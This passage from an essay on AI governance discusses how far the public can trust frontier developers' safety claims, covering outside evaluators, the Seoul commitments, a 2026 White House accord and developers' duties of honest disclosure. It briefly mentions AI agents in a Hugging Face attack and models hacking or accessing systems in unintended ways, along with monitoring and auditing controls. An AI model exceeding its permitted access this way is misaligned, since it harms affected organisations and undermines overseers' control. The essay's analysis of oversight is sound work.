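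Catch rates may often be low. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time, information or access to the model. For example, the report Wijk and colleagues would have published after two days was considerably worse than the one they produced after return visits to OpenAI.

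On the other hand, METR has shown that it will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The claim could still be true, so real flags are less clear-cut than the ones in the example. The review suggests that METR usually reports the problems it notices, but it doesn't show how many METR misses.

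Evaluators can measure some of this themselves. At OpenAI, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They estimated that their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was good practice, but it measured how much of the evidence they had, not whether they read it correctly. A better test would be for someone to plant faults in a set of records and count how many the evaluators found, though the public would then have to take that person's word for the result.

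A second evaluator helps if it catches what the first one missed. If two evaluators each catch 70%, and their misses are unrelated, fewer than 2 of the 20 misleading claims get past both, and the chance that a cleared claim is misleading falls to about 2%. If both work from data the company selected, they tend to miss the same things, and the chance stays closer to 7%.

The woman can't measure the catch rate herself, so she has to take somebody's word for it, and part of her dependence moves from the company to the evaluator. She may be better off, because METR took no payment from OpenAI, has no product to release, and exists largely to tell people about dangers of this kind. She might trust METR in Baier's sense, because she believes its staff care whether people like her learn the truth. The insurer might merely rely on it, reasoning that an evaluator caught covering for a company would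 lose the reputation it depends on. But METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and the woman can't see whether that ever leads it to soften its findings.

### The cost of explaining everything

Making the companies publish everything, instead of relying on evaluators, could help criminals and rivals. Nguyen sees a deeper problem. *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) argues that experts often have reasons that outsiders can't follow. If experts must justify everything they do to the public, they may deceive it by making up reasons it will accept, as O'Neill had already warned in her lectures. Nguyen adds that they may instead stop acting on reasons they can't explain, and then the public loses some of the expertise it was depending on.

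A developer that becomes more transparent could also become worse at noticing danger. Suppose one of its researchers has read thousands of transcripts and feels that a new model is behaving oddly, but she can't say exactly what is wrong and the model has passed every test. If her manager will have to defend any delay to journalists, he may release the model because the test results are easier to explain than her unease. The company might also choose its next tests partly for how well they look in a chart.

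Nguyen still thinks that transparency roots out bias and corruption and that people need both it and trust, though each gets in the way of the other. His argument seems weaker for AI than for an old profession like medicine. Doctors' hunches have a long record of being right often enough to deserve some deference. Nobody has been judging frontier models for long, so a researcher's unexplained confidence that a model is safe deserves much less. Her unexplained worry that it is unsafe deserves more deference than that confidence, since acting on the worry usually causes only a delay.

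Embedded evaluators avoid part of the problem because they are experts too. The researcher could show METR's team the transcripts that bothered her, and they might see what she meant. But the evaluators then have to explain their judgments to the public, and may leave out whatever they can't put into words. Their presence could also discourage employees from recording half-formed worries in case METR quoted them, which would make the records look cleaner but less informative.

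### Where to look for evidence

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues argue that people who trust an AI assistant also trust its developer, and need evidence about the competence and alignment of both. They look for this evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and governance by third parties. These levels offer a way to sort out what investigators and evaluators could establish. The paper is about people who use assistants, but the levels apply just as well to someone who only reads about the risks.

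Evidence about design comes from tests of a model and from what its developer built into it. It can show that safeguards block certain requests, or that a model behaves well in the situations tested. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack are evidence of this kind, since they showed what agents did under pressure and how they reasoned about it. Even good evidence about design can't show that the company would have published a bad result.

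For that, someone has to look at how the organisation works, including who can stop a release, what happens to an employee who reports a problem, and how quickly the report reaches someone with the authority to act. The answers could show whether a company is competent to handle danger, and whether it keeps looking for danger when looking is expensive. OpenAI excluded most such questions from the summer investigation, while METR's team at Anthropic is free to ask them.

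Third-party governance, which includes auditors, regulators and the law, can establish whether a company's claims about its models and practices are true, and so give outsiders a reason to believe them. Its reliability depends on how often it catches false claims. It also reveals little about motives, because a company that knows it is being examined has a reason to behave well whether or not it cares about others.

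The best evidence of good will may therefore be in records from before the evaluators arrived. An embedded team with access to those records could look for damaging findings that the staff disclosed even though no outsider could have discovered them, and for findings they kept quiet about.

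## Public commitments as acceptance of the public's reliance

Evaluators may learn how carefully a company treats the people who rely on what it says, but not how much care it owes them. A company owes strangers little beyond telling the truth and not harming them. It can owe them more once it invites them to rely on it, and AI developers have signed several public commitments that look like such invitations.

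### Seoul and Washington

In July 2023 seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House to make sure their AI products were safe before releasing them. According to the Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

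Sixteen companies from several countries went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, and on how they were keeping the commitments, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in time. xAI published a draft, and some other signatories missed the deadline.

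The best-known dispute over the commitments concerns Google. It released its new model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published the model card, Google's name for a system card, 22 days later. The company explained that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

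The signatories had set no deadline for reporting on each model, so Google could argue that publishing the model card late still met its commitment. But people need the information most when they are deciding whether to use a model or worry about it, and for three weeks they had to decide without it. Calling the model "experimental" isn't much of a defense either, since a model's dangers depend on what it can do and who can use it, and an experiment on the public calls for more explanation, if anything, than a finished product does.

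President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a much shorter document, on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

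The accord, which Trump called "morally binding," is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

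On 3 December the companies added deadlines. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the January deadline to review whether it is complying.

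Baier's three-part formula shows how the two undertakings differ. At Seoul, the companies accepted some responsibility both for the public's safety and for its knowledge of how safe it is, whereas the accord deals almost entirely with safety. The auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, so the public has no assurance of learning what the checks find. This is odd, because the signatories also wrote that every company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

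### Altman's warning

Suppose a man on a train goes to the buffet car and leaves his suitcase beside you without a word, trusting you to keep an eye on it. You mustn't steal it, and you should probably shout if somebody else does. But you haven't agreed to guard it, and you don't wrong him by moving to another carriage. If he asks you to watch it and you nod, you should stay.

By asking, the man gives you the chance to accept, refuse or warn him off, which Baier thought proper trust requires. Sam Altman seemed to give the public such a warning in June 2023, when he told an interviewer, in substance, that people should not trust any one company, let alone any one person, with a technology this powerful.

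If OpenAI had said nothing else, this might have counted as moving to another carriage. But Altman seems to have been talking about who should control the technology. He wasn't telling people to disregard what OpenAI said about its own models, and the company went on publishing assurances about them. Rugaber and colleagues report that Altman gave a television interview on the day his colleague Greg Brockman signed the accord, and said OpenAI needed to be able to make "very confident safety cases and claims" so that people would be less anxious.

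People who become less anxious because of a company's safety claims are relying on those claims, so Altman was inviting reliance, whatever he had said three years before. Similarly, a mountain guide who rightly tells climbers never to depend on a single guide can't use that advice as an excuse if he then tells them a snow bridge will hold and it collapses.

### How accepting reliance binds

The accord may oblige the companies even though it lacks enforcement, just as most promises between friends are binding though nobody can enforce them. This leaves the question of how signing a document, or nodding at a stranger, can create an obligation that wasn't there before.

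Cohen and Dienhart (2012) argue in *Moral and Amoral Conceptions of Trust, with an Application in Organizational Ethics* that when one person trusts another to do something, she invites him to accept an obligation to do it. If he accepts, he has the obligation.

Cohen and Dienhart reached this view by asking what could make it wrong to let someone down. In management research, trust usually means a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to perform. They point out that they met this definition when they bet on the Seattle Mariners to win baseball's World Series. The Mariners didn't win, but they didn't wrong or betray anyone who had bet on them. So if trust can be betrayed, it must involve more than expectation and vulnerability.

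Their account also has to show that trust can create a new obligation, not just draw attention to an old one. Someone who borrows a book ought to return it, but he might have that duty simply because it is wrong to keep other people's things. A better example is an agreement to meet at a coffee shop. Neither person had a duty to be there until one suggested it and the other agreed.

Acceptance can be implicit. A passenger who asks for a taxi ride accepts an obligation to pay, and the driver accepts an obligation to take the passenger directly to the destination. Cohen and Dienhart think that businesses similarly accept an obligation to communicate honestly about their products when they deal with customers. That obligation covers a bank that buys a developer's services, but not the woman with the system card, because she has bought nothing.

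Karen Jones's 1996 account of trust suggests what might motivate a company that accepts the public's reliance. In a passage that Cohen and Dienhart quote, she says the truster expects the other person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". A company moved in this way would take more care over a system card because people were going to rely on it, and not only because its lawyers were worried. Cohen and Dienhart object that this expectation explains why people feel betrayed, but not why anyone has wronged them. They seem to be right, since people can expect things that nobody owes them. But the woman needs someone at the company to act on its obligation, as well as the obligation itself, and Jones describes the motive that would make them do so.

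The public can't easily send a company an invitation, so an account that begins with the company may fit this case better. Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, observes that people sometimes offer their own reliability as a reason to act. He argues that anyone who offers another person a reason must regard it as a good one for that person. Most reasons depend on facts that the speaker can't change, but people can often control how reliable they are. Someone who offers her reliability as a reason must therefore make it a good one by being reliable.

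A friend who tells you that you can cross a rope bridge because the planks are sound may be wrong about the planks. If she instead says you can cross because she will hold the rope, she commits herself to holding it. A developer that calls its model low-risk makes both a claim and a commitment. The claim about the model could turn out to be false despite the developer's best efforts. But the developer also suggests that people can rely on the claim because it has been careful, which is within its control.

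Companies also present themselves to governments as reliable. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI told US policymakers that many building blocks of a safety framework already existed, and mentioned that frontier developers had adopted the White House's voluntary commitments. If legislators are meant to treat those commitments as a reason to build on existing measures, the companies are obliged to keep them well enough to make that a good reason.

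In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that we must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what we will do, if they are likely to suffer a significant loss by relying on those expectations. If we have already led them to expect something, deliberately or through negligence, we must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough.

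Neither of these principles depends on a promise. Scanlon's third principle is stricter and applies when one person deliberately assures another that he will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, and both of them understand this. He then has to do it unless she releases him or he has some special justification. If you mention to the man with the suitcase that you are staying on the train to Edinburgh, and he relies on this, you should tell him if you decide to get off at York. But if you have assured him that you will watch the case until Edinburgh, telling him about your change of plan doesn't entitle you to get off at York.

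### What honesty already requires

A company that has invited the public to rely on its assurances would have at least six duties. It would have some of them even without the invitation, like the duty to return the book. Others would arise from the invitation, more like the duty to turn up at the coffee shop.

The company should state the limits of its assurances, because it knows them much better than its readers do. A rating of "low risk" might apply only to the released version of a model, with its filters on, against attackers with no special training. Many readers will take the rating to cover the model in general. If the company can foresee this mistake and does nothing to prevent it, it has been careless with other people's expectations. Scanlon's arguments about what people say they will do seem to apply just as well to what they say they have found. This duty therefore applies to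 anyone who gives an assurance, including a company that never agreed to be relied on.

The accord's signatories committed to monitoring their models and to ensuring that those models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This sounds like a guarantee, which no developer could honestly give after the summer's incidents. The signatories should have written that they would try hard to prevent such behavior, which is probably what they meant.

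A company also shouldn't claim more than its evidence supports. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a weapon 300 times, and it never gives them any. Assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of succeeding. The probability of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

The probability of seeing no successes in 300 attempts is about 5% when the success rate *p* is 1%, so the test is fairly good evidence that fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeds. But if *p* is 0.5%, that probability is still about 22%, so the test can't rule that rate out. At that rate, about 50 of 10,000 attempts after the release would succeed. The company can truthfully say that the model gave no help in 300 attempts, but not yet that it doesn't help people make weapons.

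Honesty alone is enough to establish this duty, but Clark's argument also supports it, because a company can't regard its word as a good reason to act if it knows its evidence is thin. Altman's wish for "very confident" claims is more fairly read as a wish for OpenAI to build only what it could honestly be confident about than as a wish to reassure people first and find the evidence later, since he also said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model.

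A company can mislead people without saying anything false. It might try five ways of getting a model to do something dangerous, find that they work in 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 40% of trials, and publish only the 2% figure. An attacker would use the method that works 40% of the time. Choosing true statements to make people believe something false is a kind of deception, so a company has a duty not to do it whether or not it has accepted the public's reliance.

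But acceptance affects what counts as misleading. A company that has never published safety results misleads few people by leaving one out, because readers don't take its silence to mean that the result was good. Once it has committed to reporting on its models, as the Seoul signatories did, readers can reasonably assume that it would mention a serious problem, so leaving one out misleads them.

Companies may also tell different audiences different things. Duball notes that Anthropic warned, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and that its models' growing autonomy could make them more harmful. Investors expect this kind of candour because companies that hide risks from them can end up in court. The public deserves at least as much candour about dangers to their lives. Anthropic has told the public a good deal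 about its models' misbehaviour, but comparing any developer's safety reports with its prospectus is a useful check, since the reports shouldn't leave people much less worried than the prospectus does.

### What acceptance adds

Giving notice before changing course is partly an ordinary duty. If a company has led people to expect something, even if only by describing its current policy, it should warn them in time to limit their losses. How much notice they need depends on what they are doing. A customer might need a month to find another supplier. The legislator who put off her bill because of Anthropic's pause pledge needed to hear of its withdrawal before her deadline for introducing bills.

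If the company has also assured people that they can count on it, giving notice is not enough. Suppose one of the accord's signatories announces that it will dismiss its external auditor in six months and not replace it. People who were relying on the audits have plenty of warning, but the company told them it was committed to having an auditor, so it still needs a good justification or their consent.

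The public can't meet to release a company from a commitment, so it is sensible for the company to explain from the start how the commitment might change, including how much notice it will give and who has to agree. A company that leaves out these terms may never be able to escape the commitment, and it has probably promised more than it meant to.

Reporting and correcting failures is also an ordinary duty in many cases. Someone who discovers that she has told people something false, and that they may be relying on it, ought to correct it even if the mistake was innocent. If she keeps quiet, she is deceiving them from then on. A company that has harmed people or put them at risk should also tell them, whether or not it promised to. OpenAI's apology to Australia over the Medicare breach was partly an admission that it had been slow to do this.

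However, many failures harm nobody. A company's monitoring might stop working for a weekend in which its models happen to behave perfectly. If the company had never mentioned its monitoring, it could repair the fault and say nothing. But if it has asked the public to feel safer because of the monitoring, people need to know roughly how often it fails to decide how much to rely on it. The duty to disclose harmless failures therefore does depend on the company's acceptance of the public's reliance. The accord's signatories wrote that companies should promptly identify and resolve any issues and that the board committee should ensure this, but they did not commit to telling the public about those issues.

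Correcting a failure also means admitting one's own part in it. Cohen and Dienhart describe a manager at a consulting company who approved a junior colleague's analysis. When a senior partner attacked it, the manager joined in and asked the junior colleague why he had done it that way. Cohen and Dienhart call this a betrayal because employees rely on a manager to take responsibility for the manager's own share of the work. A developer that approved a model's release and later talked as if the model alone were responsible for a failure would be doing something similar.

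The last duty is to give the public's reliance weight against commercial reasons, and it depends most on acceptance. Ordinary duties limit what a company can do to make money, but within those limits it can ignore strangers' plans. A café owner who closes early on a quiet afternoon does not wrong people who were hoping to stop in for a coffee. If he has told someone that he will stay open for her, he has a reason to stay open that should outweigh at least a small saving on wages.

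Suppose a developer has a model ready for release but needs another three weeks to finish the safety report. Releasing the model immediately may be legal, and the company may have said nothing false about it. But if the company has committed to keeping the public informed, it should be willing to lose some revenue, though not an unlimited amount, to publish the report with the model. If the public's reliance never changes the company's decision when money is at stake, the company isn't giving that reliance any weight. Outsiders can't tell what Google considered before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and one late report doesn't show that it ignored the public.

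Clark explains that companies find this difficult because they need a financial surplus to survive. They therefore always have economic reasons to consider, and will often put these ahead of their obligations to people who rely on them. He sees no philosophical reason why they must do so. To do better, companies would have to take their effect on those people much more seriously and make this outlook hard to reverse, and their investors would have to accept the change.

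Clark thinks that some businesses probably meet this standard already, but that the large and powerful ones, whose trustworthiness matters most, are unlikely to. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the accord that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the report is right, OpenAI's conduct is an example of what worries Clark. He concludes that we should either reform such businesses or stop basing regulation on trust in them. The accord comes close to doing what he warns against, since it relies on the companies' word and includes no means of changing their priorities.

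### People who never agreed

An obvious objection is that the public never agreed to any of this. The woman with the system card didn't negotiate the Seoul commitments or the accord, and most people have never heard of either. A commitment that a company makes to no one in particular may not seem like an agreement.

This is a difficulty for Cohen and Dienhart, because on their view somebody has to invite the trust. They allow for implicit invitations, and a journalist who asks a company whether its model is safe could be making one on behalf of her readers. It is harder to see how a man who has never thought about AI makes one. They also reject the idea, which they find in Philip Nickel's work, that the truster need only treat the other party as obliged. They argue that the other party isn't to blame for failing to meet an obligation that doesn't exist, and merely assuming that a developer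 has promised to protect you doesn't give it that obligation.

Clark's argument avoids most of this difficulty, because the company makes the offer and people only have to act on it. By his reasoning, a developer that publicly says its model is safe enough to release owes something to anyone who acts on that claim, including people who hear it second-hand. Similarly, a town that posts a sign saying the water is safe to drink owes care to every visitor who drinks it, without needing an agreement with each of them.

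People who never hear a developer's assurance have less to complain about, because they can't say the developer broke its word to them. But the developer still owes them all its ordinary duties, and they never agreed to run the risk, which counts in their favour. If it carelessly exposes them to danger, it wrongs them however little they knew about its commitments.

### What a disclaimer can do

A company might hope to avoid these duties by attaching a disclaimer to everything it publishes. Baier's condition suggests that this should sometimes work, because a trusted party has to be able to refuse the trust. For example, the operator of a swimming pool can refuse it by posting a sign that there is no lifeguard, since parents who read the sign know that they have to watch their own children.

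The sign would be much less convincing if someone in a lifeguard's uniform sat beneath it. Likewise, a disclaimer can cancel a duty that depends on acceptance only if the company's other words and actions don't invite the reliance again. The disclaimer also has to reach the people who heard the assurance. If the assurance is in a headline and the disclaimer is on page 140 of a system card, the company can expect most people to know only about the assurance. Altman's warning, given in a 2023 interview, has both weaknesses, since OpenAI has continued to give assurances and few people who hear them will remember the warning.

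A disclaimer can't cancel the ordinary duties. A butcher who posts a notice disclaiming responsibility for his sausages still mustn't sell ones he knows are rotten. Similarly, a developer can't escape blame for publishing a misleading figure by adding that readers shouldn't rely on it. The law works in roughly the same way. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. The agency didn't need the accord to start. California's SB 53 bans certain false statements whether or not a company has asked anyone to believe them.

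The most useful disclaimers are narrow. A developer that writes "We tested the model only in English" tells readers exactly where its assurance stops, which helps it meet the first duty. Readers can't work out which parts of the report they can safely use from a blanket disclaimer such as "We make no guarantees of any kind".

The word "voluntary" means that a company was free to decide whether to sign, not that it can drop the commitment whenever it likes. Nearly every promise is voluntary in this sense, which is part of why promises bind. In the accord, the executives wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", regardless of whether anyone required it of them. That is hard to read as reserving the right to stop. The December promise that each company "will aim to" hold a board meeting is weaker, because a company that tried and failed to arrange the meeting would have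 kept its word.

A company that really refused the public's reliance would also have to give up the benefits of it. It could no longer mention its commitments when asking legislators for lighter rules, or expect a good safety report to reassure nervous customers. It would also have to sincerely tell readers of every system card not to base any decisions on the document. Few developers seem likely to choose this.

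### Promises made to governments

The companies might reply that they made their promises to governments. Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, and Trump is the only signatory to the accord who isn't a company executive. If so, perhaps only governments can complain when companies break those promises.

This argument would be strong if the undertaking stayed between the two sides. In August 2026 the White House planned to brief AI companies on a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but wouldn't comment on whether it would make the framework public, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. People can't rely on terms they have never seen. If a company agreed to such a framework in private and later ignored it, officials would have grounds to feel let down, but the company would not have broken any assurance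 given to the woman with the system card.

The accord is different because Trump posted it on social media and its text mentions the public. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its measures should give companies, customers and the public more confidence in AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, posted that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. He was offering ordinary people the companies' reliability as a reason to worry less. The Seoul signatories similarly committed to being transparent with the public as well as with governments.

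A builder might promise a town council that a new playground will be safe, and then tell local parents about the promise to encourage them to bring their children. He has now given two assurances. The council can release him from its contract but not from what he told the parents. He would at least have to warn them before their children used the swings. Similarly, a future president could release the companies from the accord, and they would no longer owe the White House anything under it, but they would still owe something to the people whose confidence they had asked for.

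Under this argument, citizens have a claim only to what the companies told them they would do, and in the accord that isn't much. They can expect each company to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee by the agreed dates, and to say so if it doesn't. They can't demand to see the auditor's report, because no company offered it. A company that wants its controls to make the public more confident has good reason to publish at least a summary of the auditor's findings. Otherwise, people will know that a committee met, but not whether it heard anything worrying.
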